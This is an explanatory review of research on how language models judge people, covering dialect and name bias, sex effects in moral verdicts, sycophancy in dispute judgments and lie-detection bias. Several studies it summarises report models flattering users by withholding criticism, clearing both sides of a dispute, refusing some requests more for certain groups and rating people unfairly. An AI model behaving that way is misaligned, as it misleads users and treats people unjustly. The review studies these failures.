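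African American English also raised "angry" ratings by 15.3 points and "toxic" ratings by 9.1 points. The gap for professional tone ranged from −14.5 to −98.8 points across the models. Llama 4 Maverick rated 94% of the standard English introductions professional and none of the African American English ones. For 22% of the African American English introductions and none of the standard English ones, it also judged that the writer had probably been in prison.

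The name effects are hard to interpret, as the result for "aggressive" shows. Black names raised it by 1.2 points on average. The gap was in that direction in 18 of the 19 models but was significant in only one. The experiment's totals imply about 750 pairs for each combination of model, question and group. If swapping the name changed the answer in a tenth of those pairs, chance alone would typically move one model's gap by about 1.2 points, since √(0.1/750) ≈ 0.012. A single model's data therefore can't detect an effect this small, and the lack of significance in 18 models doesn't show that the effect is zero.

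If the models were independent, 18 or more of the 19 would lean the same way by chance about once in 13,000 tries. But they were all given the same names, and they were probably trained on much of the same text. There were also 156 combinations of question and group in which such a pattern could have appeared.

Any quirk in the list of names would shift every model's results in the same direction. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest age as well as race. The Arab names, which software picked out by their similarity to phrases such as "Arab person", include Arlene, Shari and Rajesh. A gap of one or two points might come from age or class, or from a few odd names.

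The other groups had mixed profiles. Models rated people with Asian names more intelligent (+4.3 points) but less confident (−3.6), and people with Hispanic names more likely to be poor (+2.2). They rated all four minority groups lower on self-discipline. Törnberg reads these profiles as familiar stereotypes. Some of the ratings fit that reading well, but others don't. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Arab names less angry.

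### Separating a name effect from rerun noise

Effects this small are easy to confuse with run-to-run variation. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), who work at the contact-centre software company Observe.AI, studied a task close to a real performance review in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. They had 18 models judge workers from 3,000 real call transcripts, answering questions such as whether the worker acknowledged the customer's concern. Replacing the worker's name with one from another ethnic group changed 6.0% of verdicts on average. Changing the name and adding a linguistic cue, such as a few words of Spanish, changed 9.7%.

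These are flip rates, which count changes in either direction, while Törnberg's gap counts only the net change. If a name swap changes three of 100 verdicts from pass to fail and three from fail to pass, the flip rate is 6% and the gap is zero. Reruns alone changed 4% to 13% of verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, so a flip rate of 6% is hard to interpret without a rerun baseline for the same task. The rise from 6.0% to 9.7% is better evidence because rerun noise affects both figures. Some of the rise may still come simply from adding words to the transcript.

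In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe mistaking noise for bias in their own data. They gave models job applications that were identical except for the name, which suggested a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Each model scored the six versions from 0 to 100. In an early draft, they divided the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the difference between two reruns of one version, got about 2.4, and treated this as substantial disparity.

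Six random numbers usually spread wider than two. For noise that follows a bell curve, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations for six draws and 1.13 for two. The ratio would therefore be about 2.25 even if names had no effect, which accounts for nearly all of the 2.4 ratio.

With a corrected method, Morla and colleagues ran 34 tests across hiring, lending and medical triage, on three commercial models from one vendor and on Llama 3.1 8B. They collected the decisions in June and August 2026. Four tests were significant, all in hiring, and in each of them white men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group. The group effect was 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation of the rerun noise. Two more hiring tests fell just short of significance. Black men's names scored lowest in one of them, and a different group scored lowest in the other. The hiring tests used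 only 24 invented profiles, so a larger sample might give a different order.

A two-point difference would rarely decide a single case, but it could matter over thousands of messages. These effects differ greatly in both size and direction from the effects of dialect in Törnberg's audit.

### Why an audit of names alone can mislead

When asked about hiring, every model rated people with Arab names more hireable than people with White names, by 7.6 points on average, and the gap was significant in 12 models. Every model also rated people with Black names higher than people with White names, by 3.1 points on average. Asian names raised ratings by 3.0 points, and Hispanic names made almost no difference. By contrast, in an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that American employers gave fewer callbacks to applicants with names like Lakisha and Jamal than to those with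 names like Emily and Greg.

Törnberg suspects that developers trained their models against this kind of discrimination, because it is well known and easy to test for, and overcorrected. This is plausible, and Morla and colleagues' results for White men's names fit it, but neither study compared a model before and after such training. But the same 19 models rated introductions in African American English 30.5 points less hireable. An auditor who swapped names and asked only about hiring would conclude that Black applicants had a slight advantage.

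Researchers found the dialect problem in hate speech classifiers before anyone used chatbots as judges. In 2019 Sap and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive, as Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. The people who labelled the training data were part of the cause. When the researchers told raters a tweet's likely dialect, the raters became less likely to call it offensive.

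Current models don't seem to agree much more with any one group of raters than with others. Brown and colleagues found that the probability of a model agreeing with a given demographic group stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. The models agreed somewhat more with white raters on politeness and offensiveness, and somewhat less with them on one of the toxicity tasks. However, agreement with raters doesn't measure how a model treats the writer. If Black and white raters share expectations about professional English, a model can agree with both equally often and still rate the dialect lower.

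Hofmann and colleagues extended the question to language models in *Nature* in 2024. They gave models the same content in both varieties and measured the probability each model assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the speaker. According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), most of the models linked African American English with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the text named the speaker's race, the associations were much more favourable. Training on human feedback widened the difference, because it improved what the models produced about race without changing what they associated with the dialect. Törnberg's hiring result looks like another case of this.

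Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, also found that a stated identity and a dialect can have different effects, though they measured how models answered users rather than how they judged people's conduct. Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 points more likely to refuse a request from a user who claimed to be a Black man than from one who claimed to be a white man. Refusals nearly disappeared when the request was in African American English and stated no race.

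The second comparison is less convincing than the first. The dialect condition was a single invented sentence with several respelled words, and it left out the biography included in the other condition. About 98% of the "refusals" were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. Still, the study gives testers a reason to test the dialect itself instead of relying on a label such as "the author is Black".

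### What 35 pairs of invented texts can show

The audit's dialect experiment used only 15 introductions and 20 messages. It repeated the questions 50 times, but at or near temperature zero the repeats mostly produce the same answers, so they add little to the sample. The 77-point gap, with every model leaning the same way, is still too large for a few odd sentences to explain. The gaps for anger and toxicity are less certain, because over 20 messages 15.3 points is about three extra "angry" verdicts and 9.1 points is about two extra "toxic" ones. All 20 messages were also confrontational, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag ordinary office chat.

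One of the nine dialect features was "real" before an adjective, as in "real tired". If the standard version had no "very" in the same place, the dialect version was slightly more emphatic, which could explain part of the gap in anger.

Each request contained ten texts drawn at random from standard and African American English, so almost every request mixed the two. This may have widened the gap in the models' judgments, and a company that submits messages one at a time might see a smaller gap. The three Gemini models also left 20% to 25% of the questions unanswered, and excluding those questions could make their gaps larger or smaller.

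Yes-or-no answers can turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose a model puts the chance that a text is professional at 55% for the standard version and 45% for the dialect version. At temperature zero it always answers yes to the first and no to the second, a gap of 100 percentage points. On a five-point scale the two might differ by half a point. The yes-rate gap measures how many verdicts change, which is what matters to someone who gets an alert, but not how much less professional the model rates the dialect version.

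The largest doubt concerns the audit's dialect texts, which were made by applying a list of features to standard English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) shows that results can depend heavily on how such texts are made. It tested 17 reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training to steer it towards answers people prefer. When rules converted standard English into African American English, all 17 models scored the converted text lower, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. When people had written both versions, nine models scored African American English higher, six scored standard English higher, and two showed no clear preference.

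Part of the penalty on the converted text may therefore be a penalty on awkward writing. Speakers of the dialect had rated the output of one conversion method only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because most were social media posts with no question attached, and reward models normally score answers to questions.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) argues that artificial dialect understates the real effect. A model translated 17,479 real tweets in African American English into standard English and back again, and six open models labelled all three versions positive, negative or neutral. To screen out translation errors, the researchers kept only tweets whose original and back-translated versions received the same label, and whose back-translation native speakers had judged natural. Of these, Gemma 3 27B gave the standard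 English version a different label in 13% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 48%.

Those changes run in both directions, so they don't show that the dialect came out worse. Llama 3.1 70B also often changed its label between two versions of the same tweet in the same dialect. But the tweets were real, so the models don't react only to clumsy imitations of the dialect. Dialect clearly changes how these models label text. It's much less certain how much it lowers ratings of genuine office messages, and the true figure may be well below 77 points.

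### When "professional" means "in standard English"

A defender of the ratings could argue that many American offices expect standard English in writing, and that the models' ratings of professional tone may describe this convention accurately. Törnberg replies that the penalty has no linguistic basis, because African American English follows consistent rules of its own. That answers the claim that the dialect is careless English, but it doesn't answer the defender's argument, because a social convention needs no basis in linguistics.

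The defence becomes much weaker once someone acts on the rating. Suppose the company puts a note in the file of everyone whose messages the model calls unprofessional. The colleague who wrote "The figures wrong again" gets a note and Keller doesn't, although both made the same complaint just as bluntly. Even if the model described the office's expectations correctly, the company has punished an employee for a dialect and recorded it as misconduct. If the company wants standard English in letters to clients, it can state that rule openly and apply it to those letters, rather than enforce it through a rating of "professionalism" that is presented as a judgment about behaviour.

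The convention about office writing also can't explain why models rated writers of African American English 17.9 points less likely to be intelligent, or Llama 4 Maverick's guesses about prison. It can't explain the gaps in anger and toxicity ratings either, because those ratings are supposed to depend on what a message expresses and shouldn't change with grammar alone. These two gaps are much smaller and less certain than the one for professional tone, but they are better evidence that the ratings are wrong.

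### Other Englishes, other languages and blunt writers

The names and the dialect in the audit are American, so the figures don't carry over to Glasgow or Lagos. Abdullah and Orji added two Nigerian varieties: Nigerian Pidgin, which many people look down on as broken English, and the formal Nigerian Standard English of schools and institutions. Ten open models read 260 statements in each variety and in standard and African American English. The researchers measured how probable each model then found words such as "reliable" or "shady" as a description of the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. The score for a word is

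q = log-probability after the dialect version − log-probability after the standard American version,

so a q of 0.154 makes the word e^0.154 ≈ 1.17 times as probable.

Negative words were about 17% more probable after African American English and 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin, but about 15% less probable after Nigerian Standard English. Since both Nigerian varieties point to the same nationality, the dialect's prestige seems to matter as well as the speaker's identity. The word whose probability rose most after Pidgin was "foreign", which might be partly a correct guess from an American point of view.

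These effects are small. Abdullah and Orji found that the dialect effects were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the effect of a meaningless change, such as saying that someone likes red instead of blue. Some were also incoherent, since Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable for a roommate. The study measured word probabilities, not ratings, and the two are often only weakly linked.

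Unfamiliarity is one possible explanation. African American English and Pidgin were much harder for the models to predict than standard American English, and Nigerian Standard English was easier. The correlation between difficulty and negative words was 0.92, but it is based on only four data points, one for each variety.

If unfamiliar English does attract worse judgments, people who write in a second language could face the same problem. An earlier study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which Haq and Saldías describe, offers some evidence for this. It added short biographies to factual questions, and GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B gave less accurate and more condescending answers to users whose biographies mentioned weak English. However, the study tested how models respond to a stated proficiency, not how they rate second-language writing, and the models are old.

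For other languages, a low false-flag rate can be misleading. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages on harmful messages and harmless ones that resembled them. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling them apart. Even the more capable systems stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. A system that works poorly in a language may flag very little in it, which gives it a low false-flag rate for that language's speakers even as it misses the abuse they receive. False-flag rates should therefore be reported with the share of real violations that a system misses.

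A model may mistake a writer's style for rudeness, even in fluent standard English. An autistic employee may write bluntly, for example, or a second-language writer may leave out phrases like "would you mind". Testing for this requires rewording a message without changing its meaning, as Mayilvaghanan and colleagues did when they turned "I can help you with that" into the more deferential "Let me see what I can do for you".

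They treat any change of verdict after such a rewrite as a fault. That is reasonable when the model is judging whether the worker solved the customer's problem, but harder to defend when it is judging whether the worker was courteous, because phrasing is part of courtesy. The employer, not the judge model, would first have to decide how much directness is acceptable.

### Attempts to reduce the gap

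The simplest remedy is to tell the model explicitly to be fair. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tried this in their call-centre test, and consistency improved only modestly.

Törnberg doubts that changing models would help, because models from all nine organisations marked the dialect down. But the gap for professional tone ranged from −14.5 to −98.8 points, which suggests that changing models could reduce it a great deal, though it is unlikely to remove it. An employer would have to measure the gap on its own messages to know whether a change would help.

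If a forum raises its threshold for flagging messages in African American English, it will falsely flag fewer of them. But Sabadin and colleagues point out that it will also let through more of the real abuse written in that dialect, much of which may target other speakers of it.

Another option is to translate each message into standard English before rating it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects that this erases the dialect. The objection matters most when people will read the translation as the writer's own words. For a rating, the bigger risk is probably that the translation softens or sharpens the tone, so the judge model rates the translator's wording rather than the writer's.

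The same study tested a remedy that works inside the model. The researchers ran thousands of tweets through it in both varieties and recorded the internal activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer while it reads. The average difference between the two gave a direction pointing from standard to African American English. They then scrambled the model's representation of the dialect words and restored one layer at a time, to find the four layers that most strengthened its preference for continuing in the dialect. When the model read new text, the software adjusted the activations h in those layers:

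h′ = h + β · w · v,

where v is the dialect direction, w is the weight of the layer and β sets the overall strength.

This technique, called activation steering, raised the share of tweets that got the same sentiment label in both dialects by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. Instructions and worked examples in the prompt raised this share by less, as did further training. After steering, 14% to 37% of tweets still got a different label when the dialect changed.

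Steering requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a commercial model doesn't have. The measure of success was whether the two versions received the same label, which doesn't show that the label is correct.

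## Verdicts on personal conflicts: who is accused and who tells the story

Törnberg changed only a writer's name or dialect. Other researchers make similar changes to accounts of personal disputes. They ask a model who was in the wrong, then change the sex of the accused, who tells the story, or the narrator's mood. Much of their material comes from r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used.

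### What a forum verdict is worth

Commenters on the forum answer with standard abbreviations, mainly YTA ("you're the asshole") and NTA ("not the asshole"). Others stand for shared blame, no blame and too little information. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the verdict in each post's top comment as a proxy for the truth. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 cleared 42% of the posters whom the top comment blamed.

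A top comment is a weak standard, though, because it is one person's opinion, voted up by users who lean towards Western and particularly American norms. Most posts also end in NTA, so a model that cleared every poster could look fairly accurate on an unfiltered sample. The four models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested agreed with one another on only 63% to 77% of posts, depending on the pair.

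The most serious problem is that voters read only the poster's account. If the poster leaves out a provocation, the forum and the model may make the same mistake, and the researcher will count it as a correct answer. Paired tests, which need no correct answer, avoid much of this problem.

### The same misconduct by a man and by a woman

In June 2026, Si, Wang and colleagues reported in *Harsher on Male?* that models respond more harshly to men than to women who describe the same misconduct. Language models wrote stories with placeholders for the wrongdoer and the victim, and other models discarded those that hinted at anyone's sex or lacked a clear wrong. The researchers then turned 1,298 of the stories into posts by the wrongdoer, each in two versions beginning "I am a man" or "I am a woman". In one story, the narrator runs a small urban apiary with a partner, diverts the money for the bees'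 winter sugar and tells the partner to trust the narrator's vision.

Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered each post in their own words. Gemini 3 Pro then scored the answers on six measures. These are the average differences:

| Measure | Conflicts between partners | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive words | 3.3 more for men | 1.2 more for men |
| Seriousness, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.40 higher for men | 0.04 higher for men |
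| Share of the answer that corrects or lectures | 14 points higher for men | 9 points higher for men |
| Full blame on the narrator | 23 points higher for men | 6 points higher for men |
| Therapeutic words | 1.3 more for women | 0.9 more for women |
| Share of the answer that shows empathy for the narrator | 9 points higher for women | 4 points higher for women |

In conflicts between partners, all ten models leaned the same way on all six measures. The gap in full blame ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro.

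Gemini 3 Pro, the evaluator, might have scored the same words as harsher when they were addressed to a man. To check this, three people compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the narrator's sex. On the four measures they judged, Gemini's scores agreed with the majority on the direction of the difference 76% to 83% of the time. Bias in Gemini's scoring is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though it may have distorted its size.

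In the partner stories, swapping the narrator's sex also swapped the victim's, so the comparison is between a man who wrongs his girlfriend and a woman who wrongs her boyfriend. Some of the 23-point gap may reflect greater concern for female victims. In the public conflicts, only the narrator's sex changed, and the gap was 6 points. But those stories also involved different kinds of misconduct, so the smaller gap doesn't show how much the victim's sex contributed.

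The gap in full blame between men and women was smallest for minor violence, at 19 points, and largest for invasions of privacy, at 26. Physical strength hardly matters in invasions of privacy, so the greater danger of a shove from a man doesn't seem to explain the pattern. For public conflicts, which included bullying and taking credit for someone else's work, the models judged men's and women's misconduct to be about equally serious, but their answers contained more lecturing aimed at men. An employer who looked only at a severity score might miss the lecturing, which would give anyone who read the explanation a worse impression of the man.

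Sex doesn't seem to affect every judgment of a person. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), 14 models rated the likability of six invented employees, then rated them again with each person's sex reversed. The averages were 4.22 and 4.21 on a seven-point scale. But half the employees were women in both versions, so a constant bonus for women would have raised both averages equally and gone undetected. A separate test that changed only the pronouns avoided this problem and also found no significant effect, but it used a single profile.

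### Victims and prestigious defendants

Being wronged can raise a person's rating too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, March 2026) had five models rate the trustworthiness and moral character of a student called Lucia on nine-point scales. In one version of the story, a classmate borrows Lucia's iPad and gives it back. In the other, the classmate also breaks it. Lucia behaves the same way in both, but her combined score was higher when the iPad was broken, by 0.5 points with DeepSeek V3.1, 1.9 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.1 on average across all five. In an earlier experiment, people raised a victim's score by about 0.5.

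Each model rated this one story ten times per version. The repeated runs show how consistently a model rates Lucia, but not whether it would rate other victims the same way. A second story, about a sexual assault, adds little evidence. ChatGPT 5 Instant gave the woman 9 out of 9 even in the version without an assault, so her score could not rise in the version with one, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to rate either victim.

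Liu measured the effect of prestige through damages and prison sentences instead of character ratings. For the same discrimination against employees, the models set damages for a prestigious company at between 1.6 and about 3 times those for an ordinary one, compared with 3 times in the human benchmark. Some of this gap may be defensible, since a prestigious company is probably richer and courts can consider wealth when setting punitive damages.

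That excuse is harder to make for individuals. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor who stole from patients about a year longer in prison than a receptionist who did the same, although it may be reasonable to hold a doctor to a higher standard. For three other models the difference was about three months or less, and the doctor didn't always get the longer sentence.

Sympathy may influence models less when they have a legal rule to apply. *Judge AI* (2026) gave models a case that researchers had earlier given to federal judges and law students. Sympathy for a party influenced the judges even though it was legally irrelevant, but it did not influence the models and had tended not to influence the students. No legal rule governs the question "How moral is Lucia?", which may be why an irrelevant misfortune could change the answer.

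Models can also judge a person's character harshly for saying what they would say themselves. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate which of two hospital workers, a man and a woman, was the doctor and which the nurse. Both models combined the evidence with the share of men and women in each job, much as probability theory requires. When they then judged a hypothetical person who had reasoned the same way, they condemned that person's competence and morality more strongly than human respondents had. Models might judge an employee who reports an accurate but unwelcome statistic in the same way.

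### The same post as a stranger's story and as the user's own

Retelling a conflict can change a model's verdict even when the facts stay the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model rewrite forum posts as stories about "the main person". This changed 27.3% of verdicts, far more than trivial edits did, and generally moved blame from one party to both or neither.

Most of the changes in verdict seem to come from the general rewriting, or from the slightly different instructions that went with each format, rather than from the switch from "I" to "the main person". When the posts stayed in the first person and lost only the forum's vocabulary and format, 21.3% of verdicts still changed.

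In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (August 2026), Li, Menon and colleagues showed seven models the same 200 forum posts in two ways, without changing the posts' wording. The models first evaluated "the narrator's actions" in each post, as if a stranger had written it. They then received each post on its own, as a message from the user. GPT-4.1 recorded whether each reply implied that the poster had done something wrong.

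Where a model had criticised the stranger, it withheld the criticism from the user in 27.7% of cases (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B). Changes in the other direction were rare. Llama's rate was 4.0%, or one of the 25 posts, out of 200, in which it had originally cleared the narrator.

Differences in wording can't account for this. The researchers phrased the first request in five ways, and on average between 88% (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 97% (Claude) of a model's answers to a post matched its majority verdict. Random answers would have averaged 69%, because at least three of five yes-or-no answers always match. For Claude, rephrasing the request changed about 3% of verdicts, while presenting the narrator as the user changed about 26%.

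Still, the comparison changed two things at once, because the first version also asked for an evaluation, while the second added no request to the post. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the instructions to judge, the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The model may therefore have withheld some criticism simply because nobody had asked it for a verdict. GPT-4.1 also had only two labels, so a reply that offered sympathy and no opinion counted as clearing the poster.

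The evidence on users' feelings is cleaner, because here Li and colleagues compared two versions that did not ask for an evaluation. A user's loneliness usually has no bearing on whether they treated a friend badly, but when the standing instructions mentioned it, the models withheld criticism 12.9 percentage points more often on average. Mentioning distress raised the rate by 10.3 points and mentioning joy by 7.8, so part of the effect may come from any mention of emotion. The effect on Claude was larger when the user brought up the feeling in conversation, with a rise of 16 points for distress.

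### Telling both parties they are right

A model that clears a narrator may be flattering the user, or it may hold an unusual view of the dispute. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, separated these by asking about each dispute twice. They took 1,591 posts whose authors the forum had cleared, and GPT-4o rewrote each from the viewpoint of the other party. Eleven models then had to answer YTA or NTA to both versions. The score is

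S = (1/N) Σ c(i) · c′(i),

where N is the number of disputes, c(i) is 1 if the model clears the original narrator of dispute i and 0 if it doesn't, and c′(i) is the same for the opposing narrator. A dispute adds to the score only when the model clears both.

The average was 0.48, so in almost half of the disputes the typical model would have cleared whichever party asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.15, GPT-5 0.22, GPT-4o 0.40 and Llama 3 8B 0.68.

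The score probably overstates the inconsistency. The models had only two labels, so the coherent verdict that neither party had behaved badly required answering NTA twice. Cheng and colleagues chose disputes in which the forum blamed one side, but this answers the objection only if the forum was right. General leniency also inflates the score. A model that cleared 70% of narrators at random would score 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 without favouring anyone.

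Another weakness is that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details, according to Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*. Excluding those posts reduced the measured rate by 13 points, but it remained substantial.

Retelling both versions in the third person made little difference to the verdicts. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.40 to 0.35, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.67 to 0.68. The tone changed far more. GPT-4o emotionally validated both narrators in 69% of disputes before the rewrite and in 29% after it. If the models were mainly flattering the user, the rewrite should have changed the verdicts more, so they seem to clear both parties largely because each account makes its own narrator look reasonable. A personnel office that rewrote every complaint in neutral third-person prose would probably get cooler language but much the same verdicts.

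Newer models still clear both sides of a dispute, and how often they do so depends on how people access them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test in November 2026 with 1,000 disputes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both parties in 82.3% of them through the developer programming interface, but in 43.0% through the public chat service. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was instead 24.2 percentage points higher in the chat service.

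The study can't establish the cause, though chat services often add their own instructions. Whatever the cause, an audit of a model through one route is weak evidence of how it would judge a complaint that a manager pastes into the other. Rerunning the complaint wouldn't reveal the problem either, because in the chat services three separate attempts gave the same result for 91.4% of the disputes.

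### What a model has read about someone

A model may also have read about the person it is judging. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested this with job applicants whose profiles contained little evidence. Giving an applicant the exact name of a prominent public figure raised the leadership rating by 0.22 points with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.28 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On a second set of profiles, the Gemini result held up but the GPT-5.6 Luna result weakened. The study looked at leadership, but sharing a name with a notorious fraudster might similarly affect an employee's rating for honesty.

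How favourably a model rates a public figure depends on who built it and on the language of the question. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared models answering in English, as the American side, with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American side rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while the Chinese models were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

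What a model remembers about people's reputations also goes out of date. *Good/Evil Reputation Judgment of Celebrities by LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) had ChatGPT classify celebrities' conduct, with labels such as "illegal" and "legal but unethical". ChatGPT matched the researchers' answer in 14 of 22 cases from memory, and in 21 when they supplied descriptions of each person's reputation. Its mistakes from memory included scandals that broke in December 2023. A model could also keep repeating an accusation after a court had rejected it. Supplying newer information brings the model up to date, but it is still judging what others have written about the person.

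A model has probably never read about Ruth Keller, the accountant with the curt message, so it would know her reputation only from whatever the company attached to the complaint. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested several one-line additions meant to shift blame from the narrator to the other party, and the most effective kind was a claim like "They've done this kind of thing before." A real pattern of misconduct is relevant evidence, but the added line asserted one without support.

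### A complaint from one side

Suppose the colleague who received Keller's message complains: "Ruth went for me in the chat again. I've been dreading work ever since." The complaint leaves out that the colleague had twice promised corrected figures by phone. It presents the colleague as a victim, describes distress and hints at a pattern. Each of these three features has influenced model judgments in at least one of the experiments, but none of them shows what happened that week.

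The model's answer may not reveal that anything is missing. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models interpreted ambiguous social situations, and 63 of their 72 responses used words like "maybe" but were built entirely around one interpretation. A manager could easily mistake such a response for a balanced assessment.

The complainant may have asked a chatbot for advice first. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who received flattering advice became less willing to repair the conflict. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain this. The published version covers three experiments with 2,405 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. After such a conversation, the colleague may write a complaint that sounds more certain and includes less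 of Keller's side than one written alone.

The obvious remedy is to ask Keller for her account. The two-sided tests don't show how well this works, because they give the model one account at a time. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) comes closer to testing it, using models as jurors in criminal cases. The models tended to keep their early impressions, and a defendant's statement could hurt the defendant's case as well as help it. Keller's reply may therefore have less influence if the model reads the complaint first.

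Defending oneself can backfire in ordinary quarrels too. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 1.9 percentage points. The average effect is small, but it can decide a close case. One narrator questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models initially blamed nobody, but all three blamed him when that line replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong.

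Responsibility remains hard to judge even when a reliable record is available to compare with the story. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) had model judges look for distortions in retellings of real events. On questions of accountability, pairs of judges disagreed 65.9% of the time when the wrongdoer's responsibility was at stake and 2.7% when it wasn't. Three of the paper's authors disagreed about the same cases. They could agree that a retelling had changed the story, but they could not agree on whether the change was justified. In Keller's case, people could probably agree that the complaint leaves out the phone calls and still disagree about how far those calls excuse her message.

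## Judging honesty from what people say

Suppose the manager asks Ruth Keller and her colleague about the phone calls. Keller writes that the colleague twice promised corrected figures, but the colleague writes that there were no such calls. The manager could ask a language model who is lying, and the model could approach the question in three ways.

A language model could judge a statement by its manner, meaning the wording, the amount of detail or, in a recording, how the speaker looks and sounds. It could also look for contradictions between documents, such as a colleague's statement and an email the colleague sent that week, or check the claim against facts, such as a company's phone log. A contradiction shows that at least one document is wrong, but not which one, and even if a phone log shows that a statement is false, the speaker may not have lied. Most experiments on lie detection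 test only judgments of manner, because they give the model a statement and nothing to check it against.

### Twelve experiments with one model

In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 experiments in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, judged whether people were lying. In some recordings, people described their feelings about friends, truthfully or not. In others, people under interrogation denied having cheated.

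The researchers varied the length and type of the conversation, the share of lies, the background information, and whether the model received video or only sound. They also gave the model invented identities, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, counts more than 19,000 of these AI "participants". But they were all the same model, and the identities didn't meaningfully change its accuracy or bias, so the large number doesn't show how other models would behave.

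The model did best on the statements about friends, with 57.7% of its verdicts correct. It judged 71.7% of those statements true, which is a truth bias, a tendency to call statements true whatever the facts. If half the statements were lies, these two figures also give the accuracy on truths (T) and on lies (L):

T = accuracy + share judged true − 0.5 ≈ 0.79

L = accuracy − share judged true + 0.5 ≈ 0.36

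The model would therefore have believed about four in five honest speakers and caught about one liar in three.

In the interrogations it had a lie bias instead, and judged more than three-quarters of the people to be cheats. Higley gives separate figures for one experiment, in which the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, so it called about four in five honest people liars. The two figures average 52.7%, barely better than chance.

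The worst result came from interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. The model's accuracy on them fell to 15.9% when the share of lies was realistic. If 80% of those interviewees were honest, for example, the model would have labeled at most a fifth of them honest.

### Why the bias changed direction

Markowitz and Levine designed the experiments around truth-default theory, which Levine developed. According to the theory, most people are honest most of the time, and listeners believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. *The Brunswik Lens Model*, an article on deception and autism, describes how a trigger, such as a perceived sign of lying, makes the listener examine the message. If the suspicion is strong enough, the listener judges the message to be a lie. Otherwise, the listener goes back to believing the speaker.

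The theory predicts that people will be better at recognising truths than lies, and they are. In a review of more than 200 studies by Bond and DePaulo, which *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* summarises, people were right about 61% of truths and 47% of lies, or 54% overall. That is poor, but believing by default works better when most statements are honest. If b is the share of lies,

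accuracy = (1 − b) × T + b × L.

If 5% of statements were lies instead of 50%, the human figures would give an accuracy of about 60%. The Gemini figures from the interrogation experiment would give 23%, because nearly everyone would be honest and the model classifies most honest people as liars.

An accusation of cheating is an obvious trigger, so the theory can explain why interrogations produced more suspicion than descriptions of friends, but not why the model kept disbelieving people who were telling the truth. The study's preprint calls this a "guilt bias" in denials of wrongdoing, which suggests that the model treated being questioned as evidence of guilt. The experiments can't isolate the cause, because the interrogations differed from the friend descriptions in other ways too. Still, an employee answering a complaint is in much the same position as the accused students, so an employer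 has more reason to worry about lie bias there than the friend results suggest.

Earlier models were extremely biased in the other direction, toward judging statements true. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. People judged 59% to 64% of statements true, while the models judged 67% to 99% true, depending on the model and the prompt. The models remained almost completely truth-biased when the prompt was meant to arouse suspicion, and substantially truth-biased when it gave the actual share of lies. If half the statements are lies, a model that judges 99% of statements true can catch at most 2% of the lies.

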